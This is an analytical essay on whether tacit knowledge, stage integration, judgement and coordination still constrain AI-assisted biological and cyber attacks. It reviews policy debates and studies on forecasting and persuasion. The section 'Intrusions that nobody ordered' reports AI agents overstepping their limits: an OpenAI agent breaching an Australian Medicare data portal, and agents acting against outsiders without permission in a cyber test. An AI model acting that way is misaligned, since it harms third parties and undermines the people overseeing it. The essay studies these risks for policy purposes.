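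The book's three smaller programmes, run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, are more relevant, and none came close to success. Three failures alone are weak evidence, because three programmes that each had a 50 percent chance of success would all fail one time in eight. How far they fell short is stronger evidence, but all three predate modern AI, and the cult also had large ambitions.

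Egert thinks the book's framework suits states better than terrorist groups. Terrorists will often choose a simple weapon that will work on a chosen date over a difficult one that may never work. Few may therefore try biological weapons at all, so the rarity of their successes is weak evidence about how hard success would be for someone who kept trying.

The argument from earlier false alarms has the same problem. A series of new tools did not bring the wave of attacks that some people feared, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, but if hardly anyone tried, the tools could have made the work easier without anyone noticing. Most of those tools also helped only with particular tasks, whereas a chatbot can offer advice at every stage. In 2016 Eden asked whether the book's claims would hold for a new gene-editing method, and suggested finding out when tacit knowledge matters and what determines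 the error rate, questions that also apply to AI.

### Can AI teach as a mentor does?

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship rather than from reading the entire internet. A mentor can see a mistake the learner doesn't know they are making. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, some skills even pass from one person to another without either noticing.

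A chatbot usually learns only what the user thinks to mention. It can ask questions and look at pictures, but sending more pictures did not clearly help the novices in the laboratory trial. Video could give AI more of what a mentor sees. If AI can learn visual judgements from enough labelled examples, scientists' inability to explain what they see is not a permanent obstacle. But someone would have to collect the examples, and physical skills would still take practice.

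People can also learn without a mentor through long trial and error, and advice can shorten that process even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a failure has ten equally likely causes and each attempt tests one of them. A person working alone needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the cause. If an adviser narrows the list to two causes and includes the right one 80 percent of the time, the average falls to 2.5, including the attempts wasted when the adviser is wrong.

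This partly answers the objection that novices cannot check AI's advice. They don't need to know beforehand that the advice is right if they can test it. But the example assumes that the person carries out every attempt properly and gets a clear result. A novice who tries the right answer but carries it out badly may wrongly rule it out.

### Does automation replace hands?

If machines did the laboratory work, hands-on skill would matter less. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, which draws on interviews with laboratory operators and biosecurity experts, reports that much biological work still depends on tacit knowledge and that complex procedures need considerable human help to set up. It adds that AI may reduce this need by making more procedures suitable for automation.

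Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns in her book against treating equipment as a black box that gives everyone the same results. The examples of the nuclear designers' programs and Collins's baker support her warning. In each case, a machine took over much of the work, but a person still had to decide whether the result was good enough. So the skill people still need after automation is verification rather than dexterity.

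Automation can also shift the need for tacit knowledge to other people without removing it. The customer of an automated laboratory may need little manual skill because the laboratory's staff have it. A would-be attacker would then depend on staff who do not share their aim and could notice something wrong. How much protection this gives depends on how closely the staff examine requests.

### Does the problem of joining stages remain?

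AI that improves one stage does not improve the handover to the next. Suppose five specialists each succeed at their stage 90 percent of the time, and each of the four handovers works 70 percent of the time. The project then succeeds about 14 percent of the time. Making every specialist perfect would raise this only to 24 percent, while perfect handovers would raise it to 59 percent.

If AI let one person cover all five stages, they would avoid handovers between people but would need a 75 percent chance of success at each stage to match the 24 percent. With a 50 percent chance at each stage, they would succeed overall only 3 percent of the time. The novices in the laboratory trial mostly did far worse than that at the harder tasks, although experts in neighbouring fields might do better. The output of each stage would also still have to suit the next.

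Integration therefore looks like the most durable part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case for large, complicated projects. For smaller ones, its importance depends on how many stages the work requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that most assessments cover only the first stage of development, and the laboratory trials did not test integration either.

### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is partly about how to define tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey define it in a way that means knowledge is no longer tacit once someone expresses it. Under this definition, AI can't teach tacit knowledge in words, but it can reduce the amount of knowledge that is tacit. The Belfer Center means much the same when it writes that language models can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that such arguments reduce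 tacit knowledge to the kind that people can verbalise. Both sides could agree that AI can pass on unwritten tips and that people don't gain manual skill by reading them.

One factual question that would remain is how much skill the easiest harmful outcome to achieve requires. Jia and colleagues think basic laboratory skill is enough, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks an attacker needs the right expertise at every stage. The evidence that would settle this is too dangerous to publish in full, so outsiders can't check much of either answer.

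The other question is how much of the required skill a person can get from AI and practice without an expert nearby. Researchers can test this safely with harmless tasks. In the laboratory trial, only a few novices completed all the core tasks without teaching, some with AI and some without. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts are concerned that tacit knowledge and the variability of biology make it hard to evaluate what AI can do. Two laboratories can get different results from the same advice for reasons that nobody recorded.

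The evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is a barrier for untrained people today, and a higher one for anyone attempting a large programme. There is much less evidence that the barrier will last. AI's answers already include some unwritten know-how, and even Collins, who thinks collective knowledge is out of AI's reach, limits that claim to what we can foresee.

### What each side would do about it

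Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants policy to make it harder for weapons programmes to build expertise and integrate the stages of their work. Export controls do this by forcing a covert programme to buy from several suppliers. The parts may not fit together, and the extra work exposes gaps in its staff's knowledge. She recommends helping more countries set up such controls.

She would also add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Inspections can work even when they find nothing, because a programme that fears discovery may stop work, destroy documents or relocate. A programme can also lose knowledge when it relocates. According to the roundtable, Aum Shinrikyo lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations because of security concerns. *Bioweapons proliferation*, an earlier study of a weapons facility in Kazakhstan, cautions that existing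 ideas of tacit knowledge are too imprecise to support detailed policies, so it may be hard to predict which disruption will do the most damage.

Brent and McKelvey want tests of whether AI can guide someone through every element of a technical project, and they would use the results to make models safer before release. They doubt that better tests will be enough and, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, also favour limits on who can use the most powerful models and who can obtain sensitive enabling capabilities.

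Most of these measures are compatible, because they work best against different kinds of attackers. Export controls and inspections hinder an organisation that needs specialised equipment and a settled team, but may hardly affect one person with modest aims. Limits on AI matter most for people who lack expertise, and least for a state that can employ experts.

The main disagreement is about timing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes regulating a technology before researchers have watched scientists use it and seen where they get stuck. Brent and McKelvey consider the matter urgent. Waiting would carry little risk if the need for bodily skill and integration holds attackers back for decades, but much more if AI weakens those barriers faster than researchers can study its effects.

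Both sides have reason to be careful about how they describe the danger in public. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* warns that if AI makes biological weapons seem achievable, more people may try to make them, and one may succeed. Egert, citing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, recounts that an al-Qaeda leader said his group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

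## Can AI also take over judgement and coordination?

If AI can do the technical work of an attack, judgement and coordination seem the human skills most likely to remain scarce. Scholars of war and cyber operations made a good case for this before capable AI agents existed. AI has since become much better at forecasting, persuading people and finishing whole projects, which weakens part of that case.

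### Cheap prediction and valuable judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes people more important in war. Georgia Tech explains that they were responding to policymakers who assume machines could replace soldiers. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred photograph shows a tank. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

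The argument starts from the premise that machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as when cheap bread increases the demand for butter. Prediction depends on good data and is useless until someone decides what matters, so cheaper prediction makes both data and judgement more valuable. In war, data are unreliable and goals are often disputed, so commanders can't write down their judgement in advance and leave the rest to a machine.

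Suppose an AI correctly predicts that an operation has a 30 percent chance of causing a diplomatic crisis and will otherwise succeed. A government that values success at 100 and counts the crisis as a loss of 200 should go ahead, because the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, or 10. If it counts the crisis as a loss of 300, the expected value is −20 and it should not. The decision therefore depends on how large a loss the crisis should count as, which even a perfectly accurate forecast cannot determine.

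The premise about prediction is out of date, because agents now also collect data and act. This change alone would strengthen the conclusion, since it would leave people only the judgement in a decision. But the premise that nobody can specify judgement in advance fits some attacks much better than others. The table lists Goldfarb and Lindsay's four kinds of task, pairing one of their military examples of each with a comparable attack.

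| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Machines do better: logistics, or theft from any vulnerable website | Machines make risky mistakes: hitting the wrong target, or breaking into an organisation outside the plan |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together: intelligence analysis, or deciding which stolen files matter | People do better: strategy, or deciding whether to sabotage another country's power grid |

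Someone who can specify a judgement in advance can make it once and apply it to any number of cases. A criminal who sets up a system to steal saleable data from any website it can enter has already made most of the judgements the crime requires. The automated intrusions that Google announced in November 2026 fit this description. Espionage is harder to specify in advance, and the operators of the 2025 campaign still made several decisions as they went along.

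Military judgement is also difficult because armed forces must answer to politicians, courts and allies, whereas a lone attacker has nobody to consult. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to spread military decisions among more people, who may then hesitate or block one another.

Judgement can become more valuable without being scarce, and if it is widely available, it won't be the binding constraint on attacks. For example, someone who wants revenge on a former employer already knows what they want, so choosing a goal doesn't hold them back.

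Some of what people call judgement is prediction. To choose a ransom victim, an attacker has to predict who will pay, and to decide when to give up, they have to predict whether another attempt would work. If AI makes these predictions well, the attacker only has to supply preferences, such as how much money would justify a given risk of prison.

Goldfarb and Lindsay add that a clever enemy will respond to good predictions by changing the problem. Defenders can do this too, for example by planting false data. Someone or something then has to notice that the old predictions no longer hold. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument doesn't show that this must be a person, though that was a reasonable assumption in 2020.

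### Why most states struggle with cyber operations

Research on organisations gives a separate reason to expect that human skill will continue to matter. Slayton (2017) argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that the cost of a cyber operation depends mainly on how well an organisation can create and manage complex technology. In her view, attackers often win because their goals are fairly simple and defenders manage their systems badly, but attacking becomes harder as the goal becomes more complex.

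Her main example is Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel are thought to have used against Iran's nuclear centrifuges. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Skilled labour made up most of the cost on both sides. Engineers often pass on knowledge of industrial systems without writing it down, so the attackers could not obtain it by hacking alone and had to spend heavily on intelligence. The attack may still have been worthwhile, since both sides valued the nuclear programme at far more than these costs.

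Smeets (2022) reports in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that more than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command. But only seven had carried out operations meant to disrupt or damage something, according to American University's *Book Review* of his book *No Shortcuts*. Smeets considers people the most important requirement, ahead of software flaws, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. Besides hackers, a command needs linguists, lawyers, analysts, strategists and administrators. Without good strategy, even a perfectly executed wipe of an Iranian oil company's server might not change Iran's foreign policy.

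In Hear This Idea's interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets explains that some military cyber commands may operate only in wartime, so their staff get little real practice, and the commands struggle to keep them. Military routine also clashes with the playful, unpredictable thinking that helps in hacking.

He compares an untargeted attack to stealing a handbag from any parked car on a dark street, which takes only a hammer. A targeted attack is like stealing a handbag from one particular moving car at 2 pm, which takes far more preparation. He thinks one hacking course is enough for an untargeted attack, so the organisational burden falls mostly on attackers who need a specific effect at a specific time.

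The figure of seven states is weak evidence of a skill shortage. Some other states may be able to attack but choose not to, and some may have attacked without anyone finding out. American University notes that law, international norms and doubts about the benefits also hold states back.

### Which burdens agents lift

AI agents can already do some of the work that Slayton and Smeets describe. The table shows what they could plausibly take over and what would remain for humans.

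| Burden | What AI could take over | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Programming, translation, analysis and administration | Getting knowledge that exists only in people's heads |
| Authority | Drafting plans and legal advice | Permission from someone entitled to give it |
| Secrecy | Work that would otherwise involve more people | Records held by AI companies, and traces left with victims |
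| Trust | The jobs of some accomplices | Judging the accomplices who are left |

Better AI will not give a cyber command a mandate to act in peacetime. But a mandate is not a skill, and criminals don't need one, so this part of the organisational argument applies mainly to states that follow their own laws.

AI can reduce the number of accomplices, though it can't make them trustworthy. If each member of a group independently has a 3 percent chance of informing on the others, a group of 20 has a 54 percent chance of avoiding betrayal, while a group of three has a 91 percent chance. Automation could therefore help a criminal group even where human labour is cheap.

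Attackers who replace people with AI may also be noticed by AI companies, which can monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign this way. According to Schneier on Security, monitoring will give defenders a few extra months at best, because companies can't monitor open models that people run on their own computers.

Smeets worries most about how criminals use AI after a theft. They used to steal gigabytes of data without knowing what they had, especially if it was in a language they could not read. AI can now summarise it, which could help them extort more money. He had no hard evidence of this when he gave the interview. Anthropic's 2026 cases include attackers who used AI to sort or search stolen data, but the cases don't show that this increased anyone's income.

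### Projects, forecasts and persuasion

Three kinds of evidence from outside crime suggest that AI is acquiring parts of judgement and coordination. One is its ability to finish whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the briefs and files for 240 freelance projects, including architectural designs, video games and data analyses, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's.

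In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Many failures in 2025 happened because agents could not check their work and fix their mistakes, so AI has probably improved at verification and at joining steps together.

If an operation depended on three such projects with independent results, the chance of completing all three would have risen from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 14. But the index measures little of the judgement an attacker needs, because someone else chose each project and described what the client wanted. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that requires talking to a client or working in a team, and no opponent tried to stop the agents.

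AI has also caught up with the best human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Luck can decide a single contest, so a comparison between teams is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

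These results support Goldfarb and Lindsay's premise that prediction is becoming inexpensive. They also suggest that AI could take over some of the forecasting that people count as judgement. However, most questions in forecasting contests are about public events, on which there is plenty of information. An attacker may need to predict whether a particular accomplice will go to the police, and most of the evidence about that is private.

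Coordination also depends on persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve their results.

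In another of the experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Even that level of persuasion would matter for fraud, because AI can hold a huge number of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could overcome the shortage of human workers that has limited scams and influence campaigns. People in the study were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

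Recruiting an accomplice is a different task because the participants risked at most £1, while an accomplice risks prison and has to stay committed. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The study tested only whether AI could persuade people. An attacker must also work out whom to trust, because someone who is easy to persuade may be just as easy for the police to win over.

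### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Judgement and coordination matter to someone who wants an attack to happen, but some intrusions have happened without anyone intending them. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In June, one OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". AISI's agents had also acted against outsiders without permission during a cyber test.

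These cases show that an intrusion doesn't always need a human attacker, and without one, no attacker's skill can be the binding constraint. The chance of a breach then depends on the AI's abilities, the access and computing power people have given it, and the target's defences. Human skill still matters for prevention, because better supervision of the agent makes a breach less likely.

These reports don't show that AI can run a whole operation without people. People built the agents, gave them tasks and paid for their computing power. A breach is also only one stage of an operation, and none of the reports describes an agent pursuing a harmful aim of its own from beginning to end. The 19 cases also don't show how often such incidents happen, because that depends on how many times people ran the agents and how many incidents nobody noticed.

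Even when a person wants to attack, the binding constraint need not be a human skill. If AI performs every stage at least as well as the attacker could, more skill would not help the attacker. The constraint would then be something else, such as money, access to AI or motive.

### Motive without skill

Motive is the desire to carry out an attack, skill is the learned competence to do it well, and ability is being able to do it at all. AI increasingly gives ability to people without skill. Schneier on Security raises the concern that these people are often outsiders who have not been taught any profession's rules.

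According to the essay, AI companies are unlikely to solve this by removing dangerous knowledge from their models. The knowledge that lets a model find and repair software flaws also lets it exploit them, just as doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning how people are poisoned.

One commenter on the essay suggested that long training teaches professional ethics and also screens people, because anyone with dangerous impulses would have to hide them from teachers for years.

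Another commenter objected that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way. This suggests that motive was already scarce, at least for simple violence. The objection is less convincing for harm that has always required expertise, because people who wanted to cause it but lacked the skill may never have tried, so nobody knows how many there were.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a country's 100 million adults wants to cause serious harm, and 1 in 1,000 is able to. If the two are independent, only one person has both the motive and the ability. If AI gives the ability to half of all adults, 500 people have both. Spreading the ability further can at most double that number. The size of the threat then depends mainly on how many people want to do harm.

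As attacks take less effort, more people will think them worth trying, because motives vary in strength. Someone may be angry enough to spend an evening on revenge but not five years. The number of people who tried when attacks were difficult is therefore a poor guide to how many will try when they are easy.

More attackers also may not mean proportionally more successful attacks. A commenter on the essay argued that defences able to stop one unskilled attacker will stop all of them. This is most plausible if they all rely on the same AI and therefore fail in the same ways. The commenter added that if one of them can get in, so can the rest.
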